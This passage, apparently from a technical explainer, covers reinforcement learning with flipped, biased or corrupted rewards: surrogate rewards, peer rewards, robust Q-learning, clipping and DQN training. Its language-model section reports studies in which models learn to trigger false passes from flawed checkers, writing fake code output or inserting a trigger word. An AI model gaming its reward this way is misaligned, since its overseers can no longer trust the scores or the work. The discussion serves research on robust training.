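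A trusted check set removes the need for most of these conditions, because it directly measures how often raters pass bad behaviour and fail good behaviour. In this example, the agent finishes as long as the estimate of e₋ is above 25.6%. Checking about 400 ratings of waiting would give an estimate with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so the 25.6% limit would be about two standard errors below the true value of 30%.

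### The CartPole experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the correction on CartPole, where the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. Each step earns a true reward of +1, and episodes last at most 200 steps. They flipped some of these rewards to −1. The table gives average scores over the last 30 episodes, mostly from three runs per method. The dueling network is a DQN that separately estimates the value of a state and the relative value of each action.

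| Noise weight | Rewards used in training | Q-learning | DQN | Dueling network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Uncorrected | 170.0 | 187.2 | 187.8 |
| 0.1 | Corrected, known rates | 165.8 | 200.0 | 181.4 |
| 0.1 | Corrected, estimated rates | 181.9 | 200.0 | 185.6 |
| 0.3 | Uncorrected | 134.9 | 173.4 | 168.6 |
| 0.3 | Corrected, known rates | 149.3 | 175.3 | 198.7 |
| 0.3 | Corrected, estimated rates | 161.1 | 186.7 | 200.0 |
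| 0.7 | Uncorrected | 56.6 | 17.2 | 11.8 |
| 0.7 | Corrected, known rates | 177.6 | 185.8 | 195.2 |
| 0.7 | Corrected, estimated rates | 172.1 | 189.3 | 191.3 |

According to the paper's Appendix B, the noise weight for symmetric flips is the flip probability. The mean observed reward per step is therefore 0.8 at a weight of 0.1, 0.4 at 0.3 and −0.4 at 0.7. At the two lower weights, keeping the pole up still brings the highest observed return, so the uncorrected agents learn the task fairly well. At 0.7, each further step lowers the agent's observed return by 0.4 on average, so dropping the pole at once maximizes that return. The scores of 11.8 and 17.2 out of 200 match this prediction.

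Averaging the rewards didn't help by itself. At a weight of 0.7, DQN scored only 15.6 when Wang and colleagues smoothed the observed rewards by taking sample means, and 195.9 when they also corrected the rewards.

The results for estimated rates at 0.7 are hard to explain. If 70% of the labels for every state and action are −1, the majority vote should give −1 as the true reward. The surrogate rewards would then average about −1 per step and train the agent even more strongly to drop the pole. Yet DQN scored 189.3, slightly more than with known rates, and plots in the paper show estimated error rates that approach the true ones even at 0.9. The program may have used further information, such as that the true reward is always +1, but the paper doesn't mention any. The results with known rates, and with estimated rates at 0.1 and 0.3, don't have this problem.

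Wang and colleagues also tested PPO on Atari games, where the agent almost never sees the same screen twice. They treated each batch of 32 adjacent screens as a single state. With estimated rates, the average improvement over five games was 84.6% at a weight of 0.1 and 80.8% at 0.3. The gains were uneven, and at 0.3 the Seaquest score fell from 409 to 262.

### Peer rewards

*Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* proposes a correction that doesn't require the flip rates. For each step, the program also draws the observed reward of another, randomly chosen state and action, and subtracts it. The result is the peer reward. Both labels contain the same constant k, so it cancels, and the mean peer reward is

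J × (true reward − average true reward)

Suppose raters flip 30% of the labels in finish-or-wait, and the program draws the other labels equally from finishing and waiting. The mean observed rewards are 7 for finishing and 3 for waiting, which average 5. Subtracting this average gives mean peer rewards of 2 for finishing and −2 for waiting, so the agent finishes.

The paper proves that peer rewards recover the best policy, as if the labels were clean. But peer rewards in effect subtract the average true reward, which, like re-centring, can give failure a higher return than success in an episodic task. They are therefore safest in tasks that never end or have episodes of fixed length. They also require J to be positive, and the second label adds noise to every target. Subtracting a running average of the observed rewards has the same effect on the mean and adds less noise.

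### Predicting the true reward from the situation

The surrogate reward depends only on the label, so the formula treats a fail like any other even if 99 similar situations produced a pass. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, also use the situation. They divide the reward range into intervals and train a neural network, the reward critic, to predict from the state, action and next state how likely the reward is to fall in each interval. The program then moves the observed reward into the most likely interval.

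Using the most likely interval instead of the mean removes the bias whenever the right interval is the most common. With six intervals, this can hold even if 70% of rewards land in a wrong interval, because the right one still gets 30% and the others get 14% each on average. With only two levels, the critic fails at the same error rate as a majority vote, 50%.

The critic's training loss gives more weight to predictions that are far from the observed interval. Without this weighting, the network tends to predict the most common reward everywhere and miss the rare high rewards that help the agent improve. When the right number of intervals is unknown, the program trains several critics with different numbers. Their losses rise with the number of intervals until that number matches the structure of the errors, then level off. The program uses this pattern to choose a critic.

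Chen and colleagues tested both versions with PPO on four simulated robots, using three different numbers of intervals and four noise levels. Each version was best, or within 5% of the best, in 44 of the 48 settings. The best earlier method did so in 11 or 12, depending on the comparison. Surrogate rewards did worse than uncorrected rewards on two of the robots, even when computed from the true confusion matrix. Chen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the formula ignores the situation and is sensitive to how the rewards are scaled. On CartPole, the version that is given the intervals did best at every noise level.

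The critic assumes that the true reward is fixed for a given state, action and next state. If an action's true reward is 10 on 30% of visits and 0 on the rest, its mean reward is 3, but its most likely reward is 0. If raters give the same wrong label every time, the critic learns that label as the true reward.

### Do random and systematic errors explain the language-model results?

The largest recent experiments with flipped rewards use language models. In the usual set-up, a model writes several answers to a question and an automatic checker marks each one 1 or 0. The policy-gradient method GRPO then subtracts the group's average mark, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers with above-average marks more likely. Subtracting the average cancels the constant k, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any positive rescaling of the marks, so applying the surrogate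 formula first would change nothing unless J was negative. The flips still weaken the signal because they shrink the average gap between the marks of right and wrong answers.

Studies from 2026 disagree about how much wrong marks matter. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse random flips and conclude that when J is positive, training approaches the same final accuracy as with a perfect checker, only more slowly, and that accuracy collapses when J is negative. In their experiments with a model that writes Python programs, training changed direction at J = 0, as predicted. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write programs. Reversing all the marks for a randomly chosen 20% of groups reduced performance by less than one percentage point on average, although the uncertainty in that estimate means the true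 loss could be larger.

Zhu and Kang (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They replaced the answer key for mathematics questions with wrong answers that a model had produced. An earlier study had used the same data and found little harm, but at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were correct. After Zhu and Kang removed those, training on wrong answers alone gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones. When half the answers were wrong, a correction that used the true error rates didn't consistently help.

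One difference between these studies is whether the errors repeat. Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a question came up, so the errors on any one question partly cancelled over training. A wrong answer key repeats the same error each time, which biases the reward for that question. In Zhu and Kang's study, the wrong key also rewarded answers that the model already tended to give, and the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong key than on the correct one.

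*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) tested the explanation directly by adding different errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. Moderate random flips slowed training but barely affected the final accuracy. Wrongly accepting any answer close to the right one stopped progress early, because almost every answer soon received full marks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect checker. When the accepted word was "Certainly", the model mostly added it to valid reasoning, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%.

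The distinction between random and systematic errors explains much of the disagreement, but some results don't fit it. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a checker that always rejected correct answers in a certain format had about the same effect as random flips, because the model learned to use another format. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) finds that random flips worsen the final result as well as slowing training. Many training programs penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, and flips weaken the reward but not this penalty. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, reversing the marks on 10% of individual answers did several times as much harm as reversing all the marks in 10% of groups. Reversing a whole group puts its answers in backwards order but doesn't scramble them, as reversing single marks does.

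Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and argue that the most important factor is whether the model can learn to trigger a false pass. This fits Egashira and colleagues' results better than the distinction between random and systematic errors does. It doesn't explain every case, since one model in the review collapsed when 30% of questions had random flips, even though J was 0.4.

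Random flips harm Q-learning more than these results suggest. In finish-or-wait, J is 0.8 when both flip rates are 10%, yet the agent never finishes. A language model in these experiments receives one mark for a whole answer, and GRPO removes the constant k, whereas a Q-learning agent can collect k on every step.

The surrogate reward also fails when an agent can trigger false passes. Suppose a checker scores bad work 0 and good work 1, but passes the 10% of bad work that contains a certain phrase. The designer measures e₋ = 0.1 and e₊ = 0, so the formula turns a pass into 1 and a fail into −0.11. Bad work with the phrase still gets 1, the same as good work. Once the agent learns to use the phrase every time, the checker passes all of its bad work, and the measured rate of 10% no longer applies. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with nearly correct answers, the rate of false passes rose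 to almost 100% within about 50 training steps. The designer therefore has to measure flip rates separately for different kinds of behaviour, and measure them again as the agent changes.

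## Limiting the damage from rare extreme rewards

The corrections for flipped labels assume that a wrong reward is still one of a few known values. But a typing mistake, a failed sensor or a hostile rater can produce any number. In the finish-or-wait task, a reward of 1,000 on one wait in a hundred is enough to make the agent wait forever.

A single such reward has a lasting effect. Suppose the agent's estimates are correct, its step size is 0.1, and one wait brings a reward of 1,000. The estimate for waiting jumps from 9 to 109, so the agent prefers to wait. Each further wait with the correct reward of 0 lowers the estimate by only 1%, so the estimate takes 238 such waits to fall back below 10. If one wait in a hundred brings 1,000, the chance of another such reward within 238 waits is 91%.

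### Why no fraction is small enough

Statisticians study such errors with contamination models. In Huber's model, each reward is corrupt with probability ε, and an adversary can give the corrupt rewards any value, taking into account everything that has happened so far. The other rewards are correct apart from ordinary noise. In the strong contamination model, the adversary also chooses which rewards to corrupt, as long as they never make up more than a fraction ε of the total. Because the adversary represents the worst case, a method that works against it also works against accidental errors.

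Ordinary Q-learning converges to the solution for the mean observed reward, and even a rare reward can shift that mean by any amount if it is large enough. Maity and Mitra demonstrate this with a five-state example. In the first state, the agent can go left for a true reward of d or right for a true reward of −d. Either way, it has the same chance of reaching a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for a while, and otherwise it reaches a state that gives no reward. Expected future reward is therefore the same after both moves, so left is better by 2d.

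The adversary replaces a fraction ε of the rewards for going left with −C, and the same fraction of those for going right with +C. The mean observed reward for going left is then

(1 − ε)d − εC

and the mean for going right is the same number with the opposite sign. Right looks better whenever C is greater than (1 − ε)d/ε. For d = 1, that is 99 when ε is 1% and 9,999 when ε is 0.01%. Making corruption a hundred times rarer only means that the adversary needs a number about a hundred times larger. There is also no limit to the error in the learned values, because the adversary can keep increasing C.

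### Q-learning with trimmed rewards

Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, replace each new reward with an estimate of the mean reward that a few extreme values can't move far. On each step, the program does the following:

1. **Store the reward.** It adds the observed reward to a list of all the rewards so far for that state and action.
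2. **Estimate the mean.** It computes a trimmed mean of the list, which limits the influence of the highest and lowest values.
3. **Reject implausible estimates.** If the estimate is further from zero than a set limit, the program uses 0 instead. The limit shrinks as data accumulate.
4. **Update the action value.** It applies the usual Q-learning update, with the estimate in place of the observed reward.

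The trimmed mean in step 2 comes from Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*. It splits the M stored rewards into two halves and sorts the first half to find a lower and an upper cut-off. The fraction of rewards beyond each cut-off is

8ε + 24 log(4/δ)/M

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. In the second half, any reward beyond a cut-off moves to that cut-off, and the average of this half is the estimate. Using separate halves prevents a reward from influencing its own cut-off.

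Suppose the agent has waited 10,000 times, and 1% of the rewards were 1,000 instead of 0. With ε = 1% and δ = 1%, the fraction is 8% + 1.4% = 9.4%. About 50 of the 5,000 rewards in the first half are 1,000, so both cut-offs are 0. Every 1,000 in the second half becomes 0, so the estimate is exactly 0. The plain average would be 10.

Step 3 is necessary because the trimmed mean is reliable only with high probability. When it fails, its output could be arbitrarily large, and the learning targets would spread the error to other states. The limit is loose, so it catches only very large errors. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, no mean reward exceeds 10 and ε is 1%, the limit falls towards about 30 with the constant that Maity and Mitra use in their experiments. During an initial period, when there are too few rewards for a reliable estimate, the limit is zero, so the program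 uses a reward of 0.

The limit depends on bounds for the noise and the mean rewards, which a designer may not know. A second version of the algorithm replaces those bounds with a power of the number of steps, such as t⁵. The power eventually exceeds any fixed bound, and t⁵ passes 1,000 by the fourth step.

In Huber's model, the number of corrupt rewards varies by chance, so Maity and Mitra allow for more of them than average. This raises the fraction of rewards beyond each cut-off to at least 12ε. The two cut-offs would meet if that fraction reached one half, so ε must be below 1/24, or about 4%. The method also needs a lot of data. For a run of a million steps with ε = 1% and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives a minimum of about 7,900 rewards for a state and action before the lower cut-off is below the upper one.

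If correct rewards have no noise, taking the median of the stored rewards is a much simpler method that works. Maity and Mitra point out that the median then equals the true reward as soon as more than half of the stored rewards are correct. With noisy rewards, the median can differ from the mean even without corruption.

### How accurate the learned values can be

Maity and Mitra prove that, with high probability, the largest error in the table after T steps is at most of the order of

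m / (λ^1.5 (1 − γ)^2.5 √T) + σ√ε / (λ(1 − γ))

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here λ is the share of steps on which the agent visits its least-visited state and action, σ is a bound on the standard deviation of the noise, and m is the larger of σ and a bound on the mean rewards. The first term shrinks as the agent collects more data, at the same 1/√T rate as for ordinary Q-learning without corruption. The second term doesn't shrink, but it depends only on how often rewards are corrupt, and not on how extreme they are.

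The bound is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size. With σ = 2, ε = 1% and γ = 0.9, σ√ε/(1 − γ) is 2, which is twice the gap between finishing and waiting. Dividing by λ and including the omitted constant, about 100 in the proof, make it larger. Because of the square root, corruption must be four times rarer to halve the bound.

Maity and Mitra prove that no other method could avoid the √ε term. Their proof uses two tasks that produce identical data, each with one state and one action. For σ = 2 and ε = 1%, the agent in both tasks observes +20 on 0.5% of visits, −20 on another 0.5%, and 0 otherwise. In the first task, half of the +20s are genuine and all other nonzero rewards are corrupt. In the second, half of the −20s are genuine instead. The true mean reward is about +0.05 in the first task and −0.05 in the second, so at γ = 0.9 the action values are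 about +0.5 and −0.5. Because the data are identical, any estimate is wrong by at least about 0.5 in one of the tasks.

The general version of this argument gives a lower bound on the order of σ√ε/(1 − γ). Like Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, the argument relies on two worlds that the agent can't tell apart, but here corruption is rare, which limits the damage.

The lower bound doesn't contain λ, so it left open whether corruption must do more harm when the agent rarely visits some actions. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) shows that this extra harm is avoidable in Huber's model. Its new algorithm collects rewards over a long batch of steps and then updates the whole table once. This removes λ from the second term of the upper bound, so the two bounds match up to a constant. The algorithm also tolerates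 a small fraction of wrong next states.

The √ε term arises because the bound assumes little about the correct rewards beyond finite variance. Lugosi and Mendelson show that if large deviations are no more common than in a normal distribution, the trimmed mean's error is of the order of ε√(log(1/ε)) instead. For ε = 1%, that is 0.02 rather than 0.1.

### Experiments with heavy tails and FrozenLake

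Extreme rewards can also be genuine. When rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that values far from the mean are much more common than in a normal distribution, their plain average has a small but real chance of being far off. If we know only that the variance is finite, Lugosi and Mendelson can guarantee that the average of N values has an error of at most about σ/√(δN), except with probability δ, where σ is the standard deviation. For the best estimators, the bound is about σ√(log(2/δ)/N). At δ = 0.1%, the first bound is more than eleven times the second, ignoring constant factors.

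In one experiment, Maity and Mitra corrupted no rewards but drew the reward noise from a heavy-tailed distribution, a scaled Student's t, with a variance of 1, 3, 7 or 10. Averaged over 100 runs, ordinary Q-learning had substantial errors, while the robust version remained stable. Trimming may not explain the whole difference, because the robust version also averages every stored reward, whereas ordinary Q-learning uses each reward once. The experiment didn't include an agent that used the plain average of its stored rewards, which would have separated the two effects.

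FrozenLake is a better test of what the agent does. The agent crosses an 8-by-8 grid with holes that end the episode, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Maity and Mitra used the version without slippery ice and added noise to every reward. They also gave each goal reward a 10%, 20% or 30% chance of being replaced with a negative number between −10 and −1 billion. Even the mildest setting gives the goal a mean reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so an ordinary agent should learn to avoid it.

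Training lasted 90,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 100 runs. To judge the agents, Maity and Mitra calculated the true action values of each learned policy and compared them with the best possible ones. The robust agent's policy stayed closer to the best one than the ordinary agent's did. This result supports the general approach, but not the exact formula for the cut-offs, which doesn't work at corruption rates of 10% or more. The program must have trimmed less than the formula requires.

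Two further tests show why the agents weren't judged by their training rewards. In CliffWalking, the corruption sometimes turned the penalty for stepping off a cliff into a reward of up to 100,000, so the total reward could rise as behaviour got worse. In Taxi, it sometimes turned the reward for delivering a passenger into a large penalty, so the total could fall as behaviour improved.

### What trimming removes by mistake

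The trimmed mean discounts rare values even when they are correct. Suppose an action succeeds on 2% of attempts. If the designer sets ε to 1%, Lugosi and Mendelson's version puts at least 8% of the rewards beyond each cut-off, so all the successes count as failures and the estimate is 0. The table compares three ways of estimating an action's mean reward from many observations, with ε = 1% for the trimmed mean.

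| Observed rewards | True mean | Plain average | Trimmed mean | Average after clipping to 0–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, but a false 1,000 on 1% of visits | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.2 on every visit, because all raters are too generous | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0, but a genuine 1,000 on 2% of visits | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0, but a genuine −1,000 on 2% of visits | −20 | −20 | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows that trimming doesn't help with a bias that most ratings share. The error in the last row may be the most dangerous, because the agent would treat an action that occasionally causes a disaster as harmless. These errors are consistent with the guarantee. A reward of 1,000 on 2% of visits has a standard deviation of 140, so σ√ε is 14, and an error of 20 is within the bound once the constant is included.

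Trimming less reduces this problem. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) studies the classical version, which drops the highest and lowest values instead of moving them to a cut-off. It proves that this version achieves the best possible error, up to a constant, when it drops only slightly more than a fraction ε from each end. With 10,000 rewards, ε = 1% and a 1% chance of failure, it drops 106 from each end. In the third row of the table, 94 of the 200 successes would remain and the estimate would be 9.6, which is much better than 0 but still less than half the true mean.

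The other limits are practical. The original algorithm stores every reward, so its memory use grows throughout training, while the batch version stores only the current batch. A million rewards take up only a few megabytes, so in a small task memory is usually less of a problem than visiting every state and action often enough. The guarantees also apply only to tabular Q-learning, and Maity and Mitra leave neural networks to future work. A DQN rarely encounters the same state twice, so if it kept a list of rewards for each state and action, most lists would contain a single reward.

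### Choosing ε, or avoiding the need for it

The designer needs only an upper limit on the corruption rate, and the guarantee then holds with that limit in place of ε. But a higher limit removes more genuine rewards, so the designer should estimate the rate from a trusted check set. If 300 randomly chosen rewards contain no corrupt ones, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

Like the flip rate, the corruption rate should be estimated separately for each kind of action. If 1% of all rewards are corrupt but all the corruption falls on an action that the agent takes on 5% of steps, the rate for that action is 20%. The designer should then compare the trimmed fraction with the frequency of genuine rare outcomes. If an important success or failure is rarer than the trimmed fraction, the trimmed mean is unsuitable. The designer can instead flag the extreme rewards and rescore them with a trusted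 method, which is practical because there are few of them.

It is harder to choose how much to trim using only the rewards. According to Oliveira and colleagues, methods that do this rely on much stronger assumptions, such as a symmetric distribution. They also mention a 1977 comparison on real data sets in which trimming 10% from each end was often among the best methods, although a later analysis only partly agreed. Neither finding helps when rewards are almost always 0 and occasionally large.

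The designer can often avoid trimming because the correct rewards have a known range. If raters score from 0 to 10, a score of 1,000 must be wrong, and the program can discard it or clip it to 10. With clipping, a fraction ε of corrupt rewards can shift the mean by at most ε times the width of the range. Maity and Mitra prove that the error in the estimated mean is then of order ε instead of √ε, apart from ordinary sampling error. Clipping doesn't require storing rewards or knowing ε, and it works with a DQN, where programs often clip rewards for other reasons.

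After clipping, an adversary in finish-or-wait can at worst turn some 10s into 0s and some 0s into 10s. The agent therefore still finishes as long as ε is below 9.1%, the limit for flipped labels.

A known range is much less useful if it is wide. If correct rewards can reach 1,000 but are usually below 10, corruption on 1% of visits can still shift the mean by 10. If correct rewards have no upper limit, any fixed bound may cut off some of them. In both cases, trimming is worth its drawbacks, provided the rare rewards it removes are mostly errors.

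## Training and monitoring a deep Q-network on noisy rewards

A DQN cannot keep a separate record of rewards for each state and action, so what it learns about one state depends on the rewards it received in others. It also reuses stored rewards many times, and training often clips them or limits the influence of large errors. Each of these changes how reward errors affect the learned values.

### How errors spread between similar states

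Suppose raters overrate waiting by 1.2 when the agent has a document open, but score it correctly otherwise. A table would store the two kinds of wait separately. A network that doesn't distinguish them learns roughly the average of their rewards, weighted by how often each appears in training. If a document is open in 75% of the waits, the learned reward for every wait is about 0.9 too high, and the finish-or-wait agent still finishes. If the share rises to 90%, the bias is about 1.08, and the agent waits even where the raters made no mistake.

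Generalisation can also remove errors. A scoring model that always gives the same score to the same screen may err in different directions on similar screens. A table would learn each error as a bias, but a network that can't fit the errors individually averages over them.

This benefit shrinks if the network memorises individual transitions, which the replay memory makes easier by repeating the same noisy reward. With common Atari settings, the program draws 32 stored transitions after every four steps, so it uses each one about eight times, always with the same sample of reward noise. If a designer wants several ratings of a transition, the program should average them before training on it.

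### Replay priorities, robust losses and clipping

Ordinary replay draws stored transitions uniformly at random. Prioritised replay, which Schaul and colleagues introduced in 2016, draws transition i with probability

P(i) = pᵢ^κ / Σₖ pₖ^κ

The priority pᵢ is the absolute difference between the learning target and the network's estimate, plus a small constant. The exponent κ sets how strongly priorities affect sampling, and κ = 0 gives uniform sampling.

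A large error often means that the network can still learn from a transition, but reward noise also produces large errors, and training cannot remove these. Suppose 10% of the stored transitions have errors of about 2 because of rating noise, and the rest have errors of 0.1 that the network could still correct. If transitions are sampled in proportion to |error|^κ, the noisy 10% supply 69% of the training samples when κ = 1 and 33% when κ = 0.5. To reduce this problem, *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) recommends basing priorities on uncertainty measures that separate learnable error from irreducible noise.

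Priorities can also turn skewed noise into bias. Suppose an action ends the episode with a true reward of 0. Each rater scores it 1 point too low 90% of the time and 9 points too high the other 10%, so the errors average to zero. The table shows the value the network would learn if it fitted its training objective exactly.

| Training method | One rater | Average of nine independent raters |
|---|---|---|
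| Squared error, uniform sampling | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, κ = 1, no correction for priorities | +1.50 | +0.15 |
| Huber loss, uniform sampling | −0.89 | −0.15 |
| Rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, squared error | −0.80 | −0.12 |

Prioritised replay overestimates the value because it replays the rare +9 scores more often. If waiting had this noise in the finish-or-wait task, the agent would wait forever, since 1.5 is above the threshold of 1.

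The usual remedy is to give frequently drawn transitions less weight in each update. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the weight as (1/(N·P(i)))^β, divided by the largest such weight, where N is the number of stored transitions. Setting β = 1 removes the bias, but β usually starts small and rises to 1 during training, so the early estimates remain biased.

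*Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (2024) tested neural networks on a prediction task with skewed, zero-mean noise on the final reward. It found that prioritisation can cause problems with this noise, and proposed basing priority on an estimate of each state's expected error instead of the error in a single noisy sample.

The Huber loss is quadratic for errors up to a threshold, usually 1, and linear beyond it. A sample with an error of 9 therefore moves the estimate no more than one with an error of 1. In the example, the estimate settles at −0.89, where the low scores (90% of samples) each pull it down by 0.11 and the high scores (10%) each pull it up by 1. Minimizing squared error gives the mean, but minimizing the Huber loss generally doesn't when the noise is skewed.

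The same property makes the Huber loss useful against false extremes. If one wait in a hundred brings a false reward of 1,000 and the rest bring 0, a network trained with squared error learns an immediate reward of 10, while one trained with the Huber loss learns 0.01. The designer has to decide whether large errors are more likely to come from false rewards or from rare, accurate ones that belong in the average.

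Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1, which is common in Atari experiments, can cause bias even when the noise is symmetric. If the true reward is 1 and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1, clipping lowers every score above 1 to 1 but leaves most scores below 1 unchanged. The average falls to 0.61, so the agent prefers an action that reliably brings 0.7.

Averaging the scores of nine independent raters before clipping reduces the standard deviation to 0.33 and raises the clipped average to 0.87, so the agent chooses correctly again. Averaging reduces the bias here because the bias comes from clipping noisy scores, not from the raters. If the program instead clips each rater's score before averaging, the average stays at 0.61 however many raters there are.

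Clipping can also magnify the effect of a small rater bias, because it shrinks large rewards but leaves the small bias unchanged. In finish-or-wait, clipping reduces the reward for finishing from 10 to 1, so waiting forever is better whenever the bias on waiting exceeds 0.1, instead of 1. Dividing all rewards by 10 would keep them in the same range without changing the best policy.

### Double DQN and the overestimation that remains

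A DQN suffers from maximisation bias just as a table does. Double DQN reduces this bias using the two networks that a DQN already has. The main network picks the next action and the target network evaluates it:

T = y + γ · Q_target(s′, a\*), where a\* is the action with the highest value in the main network

The target network is an older copy of the main one, so the two tend to overestimate the same actions. If their errors are normally distributed with the same spread and a correlation of ρ, a fraction ρ of the overestimate remains. With ten equally good actions, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate falls only from 1.54 to 1.39.

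Nagarajan and colleagues measured overestimation on 57 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. Their algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, trains two sets of action values on different random batches, and each set evaluates the actions that the other selects. The two sets share every layer of the network except the last. Deep Double Q-learning reduced overestimation in 42 games, improved scores in 47, and raised a standard summary of the scores by 31%.

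Separating the two sets of values further reduced overestimation but did not always help the agent. With entirely separate networks, the estimates were often too low and the improvement over Double DQN fell to 23%. Also giving each network its own replay memory reduced the estimates further and substantially harmed performance. Training more often on the same data lowered scores too, which Nagarajan and colleagues attribute partly to possible overfitting. These experiments didn't add noise to the rewards, so they show how Double DQN handles errors from the network and the game, not errors from raters.

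In a simpler task, Double DQN underestimated values instead. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, trained agents on CartPole with γ = 0.999, where the best possible value of the starting state is about 181. DQN's estimate was 1,459 too high and Double DQN's was 132 too low. With γ = 0.97, DQN's estimate was only 3.5 too high and it balanced the pole equally well. However, lowering γ is unsuitable if important consequences arrive late, because a reward 100 steps away counts for only 5% of its value at γ = 0.97, compared with 90% at 0.999.

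### Replacing each reward with a learned estimate

A program can also reduce reward noise before it reaches the learning target. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) train a second network to predict the reward and use its prediction instead of the observed reward. In the tabular case, the prediction would be the average of the N rewards seen so far for that transition, with 1/N the variance of a single reward. If the reward noise has a standard deviation of 2, and the rest of the target is independent of it and has a standard deviation of 1, averaging 16 rewards reduces the target's variance from 5 to 1.25.

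Romoff and colleagues consider predicting the reward from the state alone, from the state and action, or from both plus the next state. They found the state alone adequate for Atari, where rewards usually arrive several steps after the action that caused them. It would fail badly in finish-or-wait. If half of the agent's actions are finishes, the predicted reward is 5 for either action, so waiting forever appears to be worth 50. A designer using Q-learning should normally include the action as an input.

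Romoff and colleagues tested their method with two policy-gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, but not with DQN. They used PPO on four simulated robots, with ten runs for each setting, and A2C on Atari games, with three runs. On the robots, they measured the gain over the better of two baselines as a percentage of that baseline's advantage over random behaviour. The average gain rose from 29% to 176% as the standard deviation of the noise rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Without noise, the method reduced performance by about 8%. In Breakout, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 cut A2C's average score from 252 to 7, while the version with predicted rewards fell only from 271 to 210.

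Later results are much less favourable. Chen and colleagues compared the same method with ordinary PPO on the same four robots, using normal noise with standard deviations of 1 to 2 and 20 runs per setting. The learned estimate improved the average score on three robots by between 0.3% and 5%, and lowered it on the fourth. Noise had hardly harmed ordinary PPO on those three robots, so the estimator had little to correct. How much it helps seems to depend on how badly the original training program handles noise.

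A learned reward estimate preserves any bias in the ratings, because it predicts the average observed reward. It can also add new bias where it has few examples, because it repeats the same error for a given transition until further training corrects it. The benefit varies even without a neural network, as in Wagenbach and Sabatelli's simpler version, which uses a moving average of the rewards in each state. This changed Q-learning's error at the starting state from +14.4 to −1.4 in van Hasselt's small grid, but in Blackjack the error grew from +0.008 to +0.031.

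### Critics that discount unreliable targets

Actor-critic methods use one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to learn their value. The critic's learning targets have the same weaknesses as a DQN's, so tests of noise-resistant critics are also relevant to DQNs.

*Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic called CWAC that predicts both the mean and the standard deviation of the return. It gives less weight to updates where the predicted standard deviation is high, and subtracts a random multiple of that standard deviation from its targets. In the main comparison, on six simulated control tasks without added reward noise, CWAC averaged 5,792 points, compared with 4,127 for the standard method SAC.

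Gao and colleagues then added noise to the rewards in three of those tasks. Once every 50 training steps, they added a random number drawn from N(1, 0.2), which has a mean of 1. Over ten runs, CWAC's performance stayed close to its noise-free level, although its estimation error rose significantly. With the noise, SAC did worse on HalfCheetah and Ant but better on Hopper, perhaps because overestimation encouraged exploration.

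This is a mild test of reward bias. The noise adds only 0.02 per step on average, while SAC normally earns about 8.7 per step on HalfCheetah. The noise also follows a fixed schedule, so it resembles raters being slightly lenient towards every action, and the agent can't earn more of it by choosing a particular one. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether a critic can resist raters who consistently overrate one behaviour. If those raters agree, the predicted standard deviation would be low and CWAC would give their scores full weight.

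*Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error* (Kobayashi, 2026) describes another method, which passes value estimates and targets through a series of S-shaped curves that flatten at their ends. An extreme target therefore has little or no effect, whereas it would still have some with a Huber loss. In one test, Kobayashi replaced each reward with a random draw around a moving average of recent rewards, with a spread based on their recent variability. The other tests weakened the features that normally stabilise a critic.

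Each method had 28 training runs per condition. Across all these tests combined, the new method lost little performance on either of two tasks, while an ordinary actor-critic lost much more. These pooled results don't show how much of the advantage came from handling noisy rewards. Like the Huber loss, the S-shaped curves can move the estimate away from the mean when noise is skewed.

### When offline learning tolerates wrong rewards

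In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try new actions during training. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found that some offline methods learn good behaviour even from completely wrong rewards. They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs flipped. On several sets of recordings of a hopping robot, agents trained on these false rewards moved well and stayed upright, and occasionally did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

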